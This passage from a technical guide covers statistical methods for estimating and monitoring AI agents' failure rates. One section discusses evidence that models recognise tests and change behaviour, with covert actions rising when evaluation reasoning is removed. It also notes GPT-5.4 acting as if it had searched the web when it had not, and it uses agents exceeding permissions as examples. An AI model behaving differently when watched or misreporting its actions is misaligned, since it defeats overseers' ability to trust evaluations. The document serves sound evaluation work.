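One way to reduce expensive testing is to repeat only the tests that the old version failed. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) updates its model rankings this way, assuming that earlier passes still hold. Apart from one tie, this preserved the order of the models. But the estimated failure rate can only fall or stay the same, even if the new version fails problems that the old one passed, so the method is unsuitable for a safety limit.

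Rerunning only the scenarios that failed tends to make an agent look better by chance, even if it hasn't changed. Under the beta distribution fitted earlier, the company's two failing scenarios have expected failure rates of about 45% and 15%. An unchanged agent would therefore fail about three of the ten runs on these scenarios, down from four, and about one of the 190 runs on the scenarios that had no failures before. Rerunning only the two failing scenarios would miss that one failure, so the agent would appear to fail 25% less often.

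A deliberate fix makes the problem much worse. Suppose the agent's 2% failure rate comes from 100 separate weaknesses that each contribute 0.02 percentage points. If the developers fix the two that the tests revealed, the failure rate falls only to 1.96%. Yet if the 38 other scenarios don't trigger the remaining weaknesses, all 200 replayed runs will pass. Treating those runs as independent draws would give an upper bound of 1.5%, which is below the true rate.

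Prompts that led earlier models to misbehave can be a poor guide to whether a newer model misbehaves more or less often. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts of this kind, against 13 changes in the rate of misbehavior in production, each by a factor of at least 1.5. The set correctly predicted the direction of 7 changes (54%), while replaying a representative sample of conversations correctly predicted 12 (92%). In three of the set's six misses, neither model failed any prompt, so the set gave no prediction. Excluding these ties, it was right 7 times out of 10, but this is a very small sample.

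The company should run three groups of tests and report them separately. It should rerun the scenarios that failed to check the fix, rerun a random sample of the clean ones to look for new failures, and run new scenarios from the operating distribution to estimate the failure rate. Only the last group should count towards the 299 clean runs, because the developers may have adapted the agent to the scenarios in the other two.

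Evaluators do not have to rebuild the test each time a system changes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures often carry over, while claims about a system's outputs need new evidence after a material change. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a continuing evaluation of language-model agents in games, makes a similar distinction. When it grew from 23 models to 39, it kept 28,573 old episodes for 15 unchanged entries but re-evaluated 8 models after updating the software around them. Choosing the new models' games selectively took 63% fewer episodes than a uniform schedule would have. The goal was to rank the models, which requires less precision than showing that a failure rate is below 1%.

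Predicting a new model's results from older models has the same limitation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts benchmark scores from a few of the new model's results and a table of older models' scores. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 points with ten. Such predictions are useful for deciding which benchmarks to run, but their errors are larger than the highest failure rate the company tolerates.

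Labelled outputs from the old version also cannot reveal a failure that only the new one produces. *OTROPE* (2026) reweights an old model's labelled responses to resemble those of a new model, using embeddings to match similar texts. If the new agent deletes backups and the old one never did, the method has no labelled examples of deletion to reweight.

### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

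All these corrections assume that the system behaves in tests as it would in use, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. If the company's agent recognised 80% of its tests and never failed in those, a 2% failure rate in real work would appear as 0.4% in testing.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1% to 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

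There is evidence that recognising a test can change the failure rate, though it does not necessarily do so. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being evaluated could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The company can't correct for this by dropping the runs in which the agent mentions a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such mentions in tests and in real traffic, but cautions that their absence does not show that a model is unaware of being tested.

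Sometimes the task, rather than the test environment, makes an agent suspect it is being tested. If the task looks like a test even when a real user requests it, the agent will react the same way in testing and in real use, so the result still applies. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real coding work to separate these two causes.

Replaying real work reduces the difference between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. On three measures of test awareness, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted misbehaviour rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

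GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of forecasting errors like this one, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4, so that the version and inputs were the same and any remaining difference came from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a difference in the software that generated the answers, which could make test results differ from real use even if the model were unaware of being tested.

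Replays are harder for an agent because its next step depends on files, accounts and other systems. Testing an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate these systems' responses, with access to a copy of the code and to records of earlier responses. Another model, asked which of two runs was real, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the code and records, its run was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

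The company could replay recent jobs in the same way before releasing a new version. To measure the remaining gap, it has to grade a random sample of real runs after release, using the same definition of failure and grader as in the tests.

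## Tracking a failure rate as results arrive

After releasing the agent, the invented company grades 100 randomly chosen real runs each week and updates its estimate of the failure rate. It calculates a new interval each time, but an ordinary interval is valid for only one planned look at the data. The failure rate may also change, so older results may gradually stop describing the agent in use.

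### The cost of looking every week

If the company calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, each one is another chance to miss the true rate. Successive intervals share most of their data, so these chances don't simply add up, but the total keeps growing. For equal batches that contain enough failures for the bell curve to apply, the results are:

| Inspections | Chance that at least one 95% interval has missed the true rate |
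|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

If the inspections never stop, the chance approaches 100%. Repeated inspection also raises the chance when the bounds are exact and failures are rare. In the earlier example, extending a failed 299-run test twice raised the chance of passing an agent with a true failure rate of 1% from 5% to 9%. If the testers keep extending the test until they allow nine failures, that chance rises to over 15%.

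*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured this effect on a simulated leaderboard of six equally good models, inspected 200 times. Two ordinary tests at the 5% level ranked at least one model wrongly in 30% and 51% of the simulations. With a single planned inspection, both were wrong in less than 4%. A method designed for continuous inspection was wrong in 1.6% of the simulations over all 200 inspections.

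### Confidence sequences as bets

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true failure rate. The company can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop testing at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop a benchmark as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

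Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct these sequences from imaginary wagers. For every candidate failure rate m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against m on each run, at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. The gambler can use earlier results to choose each bet. If x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the gambler's money after n runs is

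Kₙ(m) = Π [1 + λᵢ(xᵢ − m)]

where λᵢ is the size and direction of the bet on run i, limited so that the money can't become negative. If m is the true rate, no strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/α is then at most α. For 95% confidence, the company excludes every m against which the gambler has reached $20 and keeps the rest.

A convenient way to bet is to guess that the true rate is q. Each failure then multiplies the gambler's money by q/m, and each pass multiplies it by (1−q)/(1−m). Against m = 1%, a guess of q = 0 turns $1 into $20 after 299 clean runs, which matches the earlier bound for a test with no failures, but a single failure loses all the money. With a guess of q = 0.5%, reaching $20 takes 595 clean runs, but a failure only halves the money, and about 138 more passes recover the loss.

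The gambler can also divide the first dollar among many guesses. If the division follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the total after k failures in n runs is

Kₙ(m) = B(a+k, b+n−k) / [B(a, b) · mᵏ(1−m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

where B is the beta function. With a = 1 and b = 299, most of the money is on guesses below 1%. The next table shows when the upper end of the confidence sequence falls below 1%:

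| Failures so far | Runs needed with one planned look | Runs needed with a look after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 380 |
| 1 | 473 | 635 |
| 2 | 628 | 851 |

Continuous inspection takes 27% to 36% more runs, but the company doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Beta(1, 299) is also the informative prior under which the company would have accepted the agent before testing it, but it does much less harm here because a bad choice of bets widens the interval without reducing its coverage.

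For the original 4 failures in 200 runs, treated as independent, the confidence sequence gives 0.2% to 7.2%. This is about 1.6 times as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.5% to 5.0%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) likewise finds that, in large samples, an interval that stays valid as results arrive is less than twice as wide as one for a fixed sample size.

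The betting formula works for any result between 0 and 1, so the company can enter the average of a scenario's five runs as a single result. This avoids counting related failures as separate evidence.

### What the sequence covers when the rate drifts

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that every run has the same expected failure rate, given the earlier results. If the rate changes, there is no single true value for the sequence to contain. Howard and colleagues derive a sequence that remains valid under drift, but it covers the running average of the rates so far. For pass–fail results, the 95% sequence is

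p̂ ± [ 1.7√(V(ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13 ] / n

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, and V is the larger of 1 and the sum of squared differences between each result and the average of the results before it. This simple formula gives a wider interval than necessary when the sample is small. For 4 failures in 200 runs, the interval's upper end is about 13%.

More data would narrow the interval but not make it more current. Suppose the agent fails 0.5% of the time for eight weeks, and then a change in the company's software raises the rate to 3%. Four weeks later, the average rate over all 1,200 graded runs is 1.3%. Even an exact estimate of that average would be less than half the current rate.

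### Three ways to follow today's rate

A moving window calculates an ordinary estimate from only the W most recent runs. A larger W reduces the sampling error, but the estimate takes W runs to fully reflect an abrupt change in the failure rate.

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of old results gradually. If kₜ is the number of failures in week t and nₜ the number of runs, the estimate is

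p̂ₜ = Σ γʲ kₜ₋ⱼ / Σ γʲ nₜ₋ⱼ

where j is the age of a result in weeks and γ is between 0 and 1. This is the power prior from the previous section with a weight that depends on age instead of version. After a sudden change, a share γʲ of the gap remains after j weeks. In a long series with equal batches, the estimate is as precise as one from (1+γ)/(1−γ) weeks of data. With γ = 0.75, that is seven weeks.

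A random-walk model describes the change itself:

ln(pₜ/(1−pₜ)) = ln(pₜ₋₁/(1−pₜ₋₁)) + εₜ, with εₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

kₜ ~ Binomial(nₜ, pₜ)

On the log-odds scale, a doubling from 0.5% is about as likely as a doubling from 2%. Each week, the assessor spreads out last week's posterior distribution to allow for a change in the rate, then reweights each possible rate by how well it predicts the new count. This gives a posterior band for each week's rate.

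To compare the methods, suppose the company finds 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1 failures in the first eight weeks, and 2, 4, 3 and 3 in the four weeks after the change. The random walk in the table uses a simplified set of rates that double from 0.125% to 8%, all equally likely at first. Each week the rate has a 10% chance of moving up one step and a 10% chance of moving down one.

| Week | True rate | Two-week window | Eight-week window | Discounting, γ = 0.75 | Random walk: mean (90% band) |
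|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% (0.25% to 2%) |
| 8 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% (0.125% to 1%) |
| 9 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% (0.25% to 2%) |
| 10 | 3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.0% (1% to 4%) |
| 12 | 3% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% (1% to 4%) |

The short window reacts fastest, but its estimate is 1.5% both in week 5, when the failure rate hasn't changed, and in week 9, when the rate has risen sixfold. If the rate stays at 0.5%, a two-week window has an 8% chance of containing three or more failures. Over a year of separate two-week windows, the chance that at least one contains that many is almost 90%.

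The long window gives a steadier estimate but responds slowly to change. In week 10, its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.6% to 2.3%, which excludes the true rate of 3%. The random walk falls between the two windows, and its band shows how uncertain the estimate is. But the band also excludes the true rate in week 9, because the model assumes the rate changes in small steps and it actually jumped.

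Larger steps, like a shorter window, make the model respond faster to changes but make its estimates noisier. A few failures can't show which step size is right, so the company should base it on how much earlier agents' rates moved and report the band for several step sizes. With all three methods, checking the intervals repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely, so an estimate that crosses 1% in one week should not count as an alarm by itself.

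### Detecting a harmful rise

A company that only needs to know when the agent has become too unreliable can test for that directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, design such a test to ignore changes in the inputs that do no harm:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the tests before release.
2. Add the largest increase that the company is willing to tolerate.
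3. Grade runs after release and update a lower confidence sequence for the failure rate.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower sequence exceeds the total from step 2.

If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A fixed limit, such as the company's 1%, can also replace the first two steps of the test.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerated increase of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Of the image distortions they tested, only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, although people can still easily read shifted digits. The test therefore responded to the network's errors rather than to how different the images looked. It needs correct labels, so its speed depends on how many runs the experts can grade.

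For the company, the gambler now bets that the rate is above 1%. As long as the true rate never exceeds 1%, the bets make no profit on average, even if the rate moves around below the limit. If the rate rises to p and the gambler's guess is also p, the average number of runs before an alarm is roughly

ln(1/δ) / [ p ln(p/m) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−m)) ]

where m is the limit and δ the chance of a false alarm. With m = 1% and δ = 5%, the detection delays are:

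| New failure rate | Graded runs before an alarm | Weeks at 100 runs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | Less than 1 |
| 3% | 230 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 770 | 7.7 |
| 1.5% | 2,700 | 27 |

These delays are for a test that starts when the rate changes. If it starts earlier, the gambler loses money during the good weeks and has to win it back. In the 12-week example, a gambler who guesses 3% has less than a thousandth of a cent left after week 8. Four weeks after the change, the gambler still has less than one cent, and an alarm requires $20.

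The usual remedy is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. The test started in week 9 reaches $20 in week 11. But running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm, which weakens the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Lorden that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which here is only 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of at least five years, the company would need a threshold of $260, and the test started in week 9 would have reached only about $193 by the end of week 12.

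### Monitoring real systems

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied restarted tests to models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. Xu replayed historical US loan records, with 20,000 loans in each month's test. Many more borrowers repay early when interest rates fall, so a change in the number of early repayments does not show that a model has become worse at telling borrowers apart. Xu therefore took each month's total as given and tested only whether the model's scores still predicted which loans were repaid early.

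One method started a new confidence sequence every month and raised an alarm when the sequences no longer had any value in common. With monitoring from January 2016, it detected in April 2018 that the scores of a model unchanged since 2015 had become less predictive. In August 2019, it detected that the scores of a model retrained every January had become more predictive. The method's false-alarm guarantee can be very cautious. The guaranteed average time to a false alarm was only 20 months, but in simulations with no change, at most about 4% of the 116-month histories had an alarm.

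A less expensive kind of monitoring tracks a model's inputs, which requires no labels. It can give an early warning, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, tracked the 48 inputs of a hospitalization-risk model in live use and in mid-2023 detected a shift in one of them, a blood test result. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for separate tests of changes in the data and in performance. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

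### Reliability growth after repairs

If developers repair the agent after every failure, they expect the rate to fall. Reliability-growth models estimate how quickly. In the Crow–AMSAA model, which *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies to self-driving cars, the expected number of failures in the first t runs is

a · tᵇ

and the failure rate at run t is a·b·tᵇ⁻¹. If b is below 1, the rate is falling. With k failures at runs t₁ to tₖ in a test of T runs, the estimate of b is k / Σ ln(T/tᵢ), and the estimated rate at the end of the test is bk/T.

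Suppose the company's agent fails on runs 40, 150, 380 and 800 of 1,000 and is repaired after each failure. The estimate of b is 0.63, and the estimated current failure rate is 0.25%, compared with an average of 0.4% over the test. Although the gaps between failures lengthened, the 95% interval for b is about 0.17 to 1.4, so the results are also compatible with repairs that made no difference or made the agent worse.

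The model assumes that the failure rate follows one smooth trend, which may fall or rise. The estimate of the current rate can therefore be wrong if the last repair added a serious new fault, such as a new way for the agent to exceed its permissions, because the failure times before that repair could not reveal it. Many other growth models assume that repairs add no new faults, and imply that failures eventually disappear if testing and repair continue. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) doubts that this holds for AI and describes a model by Bastani and Chen with two sources of failure, one that declines over time and one that stays constant. A company that ignored the constant source would eventually predict too low a rate.

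Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat every update to an AI system as a repair and look for growth in reliability in records from California's roads. Their data cover 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They model each company's monthly count per mile as rising or falling at a constant percentage rate.

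Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month. If the events were independent, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points and the fall would be almost significant. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the data no longer showed a clear trend. After the correction, the data still showed a fall at Cruise and Pony AI, while Zoox's rate stayed flat. Disengagements also depend on when the safety driver chooses to take over, so a falling rate may partly reflect changes in the drivers' behaviour.

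*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends fitting several growth models and comparing how well each predicts the next failures. Four failures are too few for the company to make that comparison usefully. It can use a growth model to plan how much more repair and testing the agent may need, but it should base its decision about the 1% limit on runs of the repaired version.

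## Checking and reporting an interval before a decision

An interval can be too narrow without looking wrong, because the data used to compute it often can't show whether the method's assumptions hold. Before the invented company compares an upper bound with its 1% limit, it should check how the method performs when the true failure rate is known, and how much the bound depends on each assumption.

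### Simulating the whole test

In a simulation the assessor sets the true failure rate, so it is possible to count how often the bound contains it:

1. Choose several plausible truths, each with an overall failure rate and a pattern of failures.
2. Generate results with the real design, here 40 scenarios with five runs each, including the grader's likely mistakes.
3. Apply the planned analysis to them exactly, including any choice that depends on the data.
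4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the upper bound is at or above the true rate.

With 2,000 repetitions, a coverage of 95% is measured with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

When the assumed truth is simple, probability formulas give the coverage that such a simulation would approach. The table compares two one-sided 95% bounds for the company's design. The pooled bound treats the 200 runs as independent, and the adjusted bound treats them as 80 independent runs, the number implied by the correlation of 0.37.

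| Runs of one scenario | Pooled, true rate 2% | Adjusted, true rate 2% | Pooled, true rate 5% | Adjusted, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Correlation of 0.37 | 89% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| Always the same result | 55% | 100% | 87% | 87% |

When runs of a scenario tend to fail together, the pooled bound contains the true rate less often than its confidence level requires. The adjusted bound always contains a true rate of 2%, because it is 3.7% even when no run fails, but its coverage is also too low in the last row, where the real correlation is higher than assumed. The adjusted columns make the method look somewhat better than it is because they use a correlation of 0.37 in every test. An assessor who estimates the correlation from the data has to re-estimate it in every repetition. At a true rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.37, about 11% of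 tests would have no failures to estimate it from.

The simulation should include agents that are just bad enough to reject. Suppose the company tried to meet its 299-run plan with 60 scenarios run five times each. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time if the runs were independent, but 19% of the time if runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.37.

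### Back-testing on known failure rates

A simulation tests the method only in scenarios that someone thought of. In a back-test, the assessor applies the method to a real system whose failure rate is known from a large direct count, as Reichherzer and colleagues did for ALE. If the company had 10,000 graded runs of an older agent, it could repeatedly draw a test of the usual size from them, calculate the bound each time and compare it with the failure rate across all 10,000 runs.

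Repeated draws from one agent's record show how well the method works for that agent. They are much weaker evidence of how well it will work for the next agent, so the company needs back-tests on several systems or kinds of work. It would need 59 independent back-tests without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that a bound misses no more than 5% of the time. Ten without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. A few back-tests can therefore reveal a bad method but can't establish that a bound has 95% coverage.

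A method can also rank systems correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with real use for models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they ignore warnings. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests are useful for choosing between two models, but a company that has set a limit on the failure rate needs an accurate estimate of that rate.

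### Scoring estimates of very rare failures

When back-tests cover rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the average squared error is a poor way to combine the errors into one score because the most common failures dominate it. A tenfold overestimate of a rate of one in 100,000 adds 100 million times as much as a tenfold overestimate of one in a billion. Estimating zero for the rarer failure adds less to the score than a 1% error in the rate of the more common one. Squaring the error in the logarithm of the rate gives a tenfold overestimate the same weight at both rates, but the score is infinite if any estimate is zero.

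Parulekar and Liu propose a different score, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

B = ∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The assessor multiplies each B by p^(α−2) before averaging, so that a tenfold error costs almost the same at every rate. A small constant, ε, keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If ε is negligible, a tenfold error has these costs:

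| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Oversight of product safety |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | Audits of catastrophic risk |

An optional extra weight gives the rarest failures more influence on the average. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate.

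Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare four methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Each method estimated how often a model, given random input, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Two methods search for inputs that produce the token, and for the rarest tokens they often found none and estimated zero. A third, called QLD, recombines parts of the model's internal activations and tends to overestimate. The fourth is their own GA-AMLS, a version of splitting that works on the activations.

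The ranking depended on α. With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD did better because its overestimates added little to the loss. These are averages, and results varied widely between kinds of input. With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS scored 6 and QLD 58 on one kind of input for the one-layer model. On another kind, for the two-layer model, GA-AMLS scored 273 and QLD 66.

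The penalty for an estimate of zero also depends on ε. With the value used in the neutral comparison, the penalty for estimating zero when the rate is one in a billion is about 30, ten times the penalty for a tenfold error. Varying ε over four orders of magnitude did not change the rankings of the methods. The reference rates also contain error. A rate of one in a billion was based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

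An assessor who will report an upper bound should probably use the neutral setting to choose the estimator. The bound already adds caution, and an estimator that scores best by overestimating would add an unknown amount more. The loss scores only the point estimates, so a method with a low loss still needs a coverage check.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next check is to recalculate the upper bound with one assumption changed and record how far the bound moves. In its base case, the company treats the 200 runs as 80 independent ones, assumes the testers caught every failure, weights the eight families equally and uses no prior.

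| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Base case | 6.9% |
| All 200 runs are independent | 4.5% |
| The correlation between runs of a scenario is 0.6 | 8.3% |
| The testers caught only 68% of failures | 10.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.0% |
| Informative prior, Beta(1, 299) | 1.5% |
| The family with three failures makes up half of the work | About 26% |

The 68% is the low end of the interval from the earlier example, where a grader caught 18 of 20 planted failures. Every bound is above 1%, so the company's conclusion does not depend on any single choice in the table. The informative prior moves the bound more than any change in how the runs are correlated, but the mix of work moves it most, so the company should find out how often that family of jobs comes up before it refines its statistics.

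Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. If the testers caught only 68% of failures and the worst family made up half of the work, the bound would be about 38%. The assessor should therefore add a row that combines the pessimistic but plausible values.

With other methods, analysts should vary other assumptions, such as the discount on results from an old version or the proposal distribution in importance sampling. Each new proposal needs new runs, so comparing proposals in simulation first saves money. Analysts should also vary the fitted model, as METR's mistaken penalty on steep curves showed.

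### From the interval to a decision

There are three possible conclusions when the company compares the interval with its limit:

| Result | Conclusion | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| The upper bound is below 1% | The failure rate is low enough | Grant the permissions |
| The lower bound is above 1% | The failure rate is too high | Repair the agent |
| The limit lies between the bounds | The test has shown neither | Test more, or restrict what the agent can do |

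With 4 failures and an effective sample size of 80, the one-sided bounds are about 0.3% and 6.9%, so the company's test has shown neither.

It is a serious mistake to accept a system because nobody has shown that its failure rate is too high. Suppose the company rejected an agent only if the lower bound on its failure rate was above 1%, and ran just 20 independent trials. One failure would give a lower bound of about 0.3%, so the company would accept the agent. An agent that fails 5% of the time would have a 74% chance of passing. This rule gives developers a reason to run fewer trials, because a smaller test is less likely to show that a bad agent fails too often. If the company instead required an upper bound below 1%, no agent could pass with only 20 trials, even if it never failed.

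The company can work out before testing which results would settle the question. With 200 independent runs, six or more failures show that the rate is above 1%, and any result from zero to five leaves the question open.

Developers should also state the threshold in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card (the developer's description of a model and its test results) for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have. Without an answer, readers can't tell how close a result came to changing the decision.

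### Spending the next tests

If the result is inconclusive, the company should spend its next money on whatever narrows the interval most. It can compare the sources of error by their standard errors. The last two rows of this table assume the company estimated the worst family's share of the work, 12.5%, from 50 recent jobs, and the testers' sensitivity from 20 planted failures.

| Source of error | Standard error, in points |
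|---|---|
| Which scenarios the testers wrote | 1.35 |
| Chance within each scenario | 0.79 |
| The worst family's share of the work | 0.53 |
| The testers' sensitivity | 0.15 |

Variances add, so the scenarios account for about two thirds of the total variance and the testers' sensitivity for less than 1%. Planting more failures would barely narrow the interval, even though it might be the easiest check to run.

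The company should also weigh the cost of each new observation against how much it would reduce the variance. If a source contributes variance V and the company has n observations of it, one more reduces the variance by roughly V/n. A new scenario with five runs therefore reduces the variance about 11 times as much as looking up what kind of work one more recent job involved. If looking up a job costs less than an eleventh as much as a new scenario, the company should look up jobs first.

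These standard errors describe the current estimate, so the company should recalculate them after each batch. If it also plans to recalculate the upper bound each time, it needs a confidence sequence or a stopping rule fixed in advance.

### What a report has to contain

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions of any safety evaluation, as scientists do of a paper: what did it measure, and what claims does that support? A reader can answer them for a failure rate only if the report gives enough detail to recalculate the interval. For the company's first test, the report would contain:

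| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The chance that one run exceeds the agent's permissions, with eight families of jobs weighted equally |
| Counts and units | 4 failures in 200 runs, from 2 of 40 scenarios and 2 of 8 families |
| Dependence | Five runs per scenario, with an estimated correlation of 0.37 |
| Grader checks | Testers judged the runs, but nobody measured how many failures they missed |
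| Version and dates | The model, instructions, tools and filters, and the first and last day of testing |
| Stopping rule | 200 runs planned in advance, with one analysis at the end |
| Method and assumptions | Clopper–Pearson bound of 6.9% for an effective sample size of 80, and the bounds under other assumptions |

The counts are the most important entry, since a reader who has them can calculate another interval. A percentage alone doesn't allow this.

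### Anthropic's guidance and its system cards

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledged that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the guidance recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results. It also warns that results can change with details such as the order of the answer options.

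These recommendations cover several entries in the table above. But a developer could report statistical uncertainty and still mislead readers, for example by treating repeated runs of one scenario as independent.

The system cards show why counts matter when a rate is close to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. *Section 8*, part of an independent digest of the card, gives the share of harmless requests about child safety that the model refused as 0.04%, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A rate that rounds to 0.04% requires at least 2,200 or so responses, but it could come from quite different tests:

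| Possible test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 refusals in 25,000 independent responses | 0.07% |
| 1 refusal in 2,500 independent responses | 0.19% |
| 1 refusal in 2,500 responses, equivalent to 250 independent ones | 1.3% |

The last row could apply if the test ran 250 prompts ten times each and the model nearly always gave the same result for a given prompt. The improvement over Opus 4.6 would be clear in the first two cases but not in the third. A low refusal rate for harmless requests also doesn't show how often the model helps with harmful ones. Ryan reports that the guidance recommends measuring both.

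The digest also reports that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 94% of Mythos Preview's responses were appropriate, compared with 64% of Opus 4.6's. It attributes the improvement to updated graders that check, among other things, whether the model refers people to crisis services. The two figures are comparable only if the same graders marked both models' conversations, so a report has to state which grader produced each figure.

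Some conclusions in system cards aren't rates, so a customer can't compare them with a tolerated failure rate such as 1%. For example, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low" alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This overall judgement may be sound, and it draws on more than counts of failures.

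A precise percentage can be hard to use too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one from the Mythos 5.2 card. A judge model found that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema argues that the card leaves the real prevalence unclear and gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Someone estimating a failure rate from the audit can't rule out failures in any of those transcripts without an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

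Anthropic's cards report versions and dates better. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections. One correction changed the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Anyone repeating the test from the original card would have used the wrong setting.
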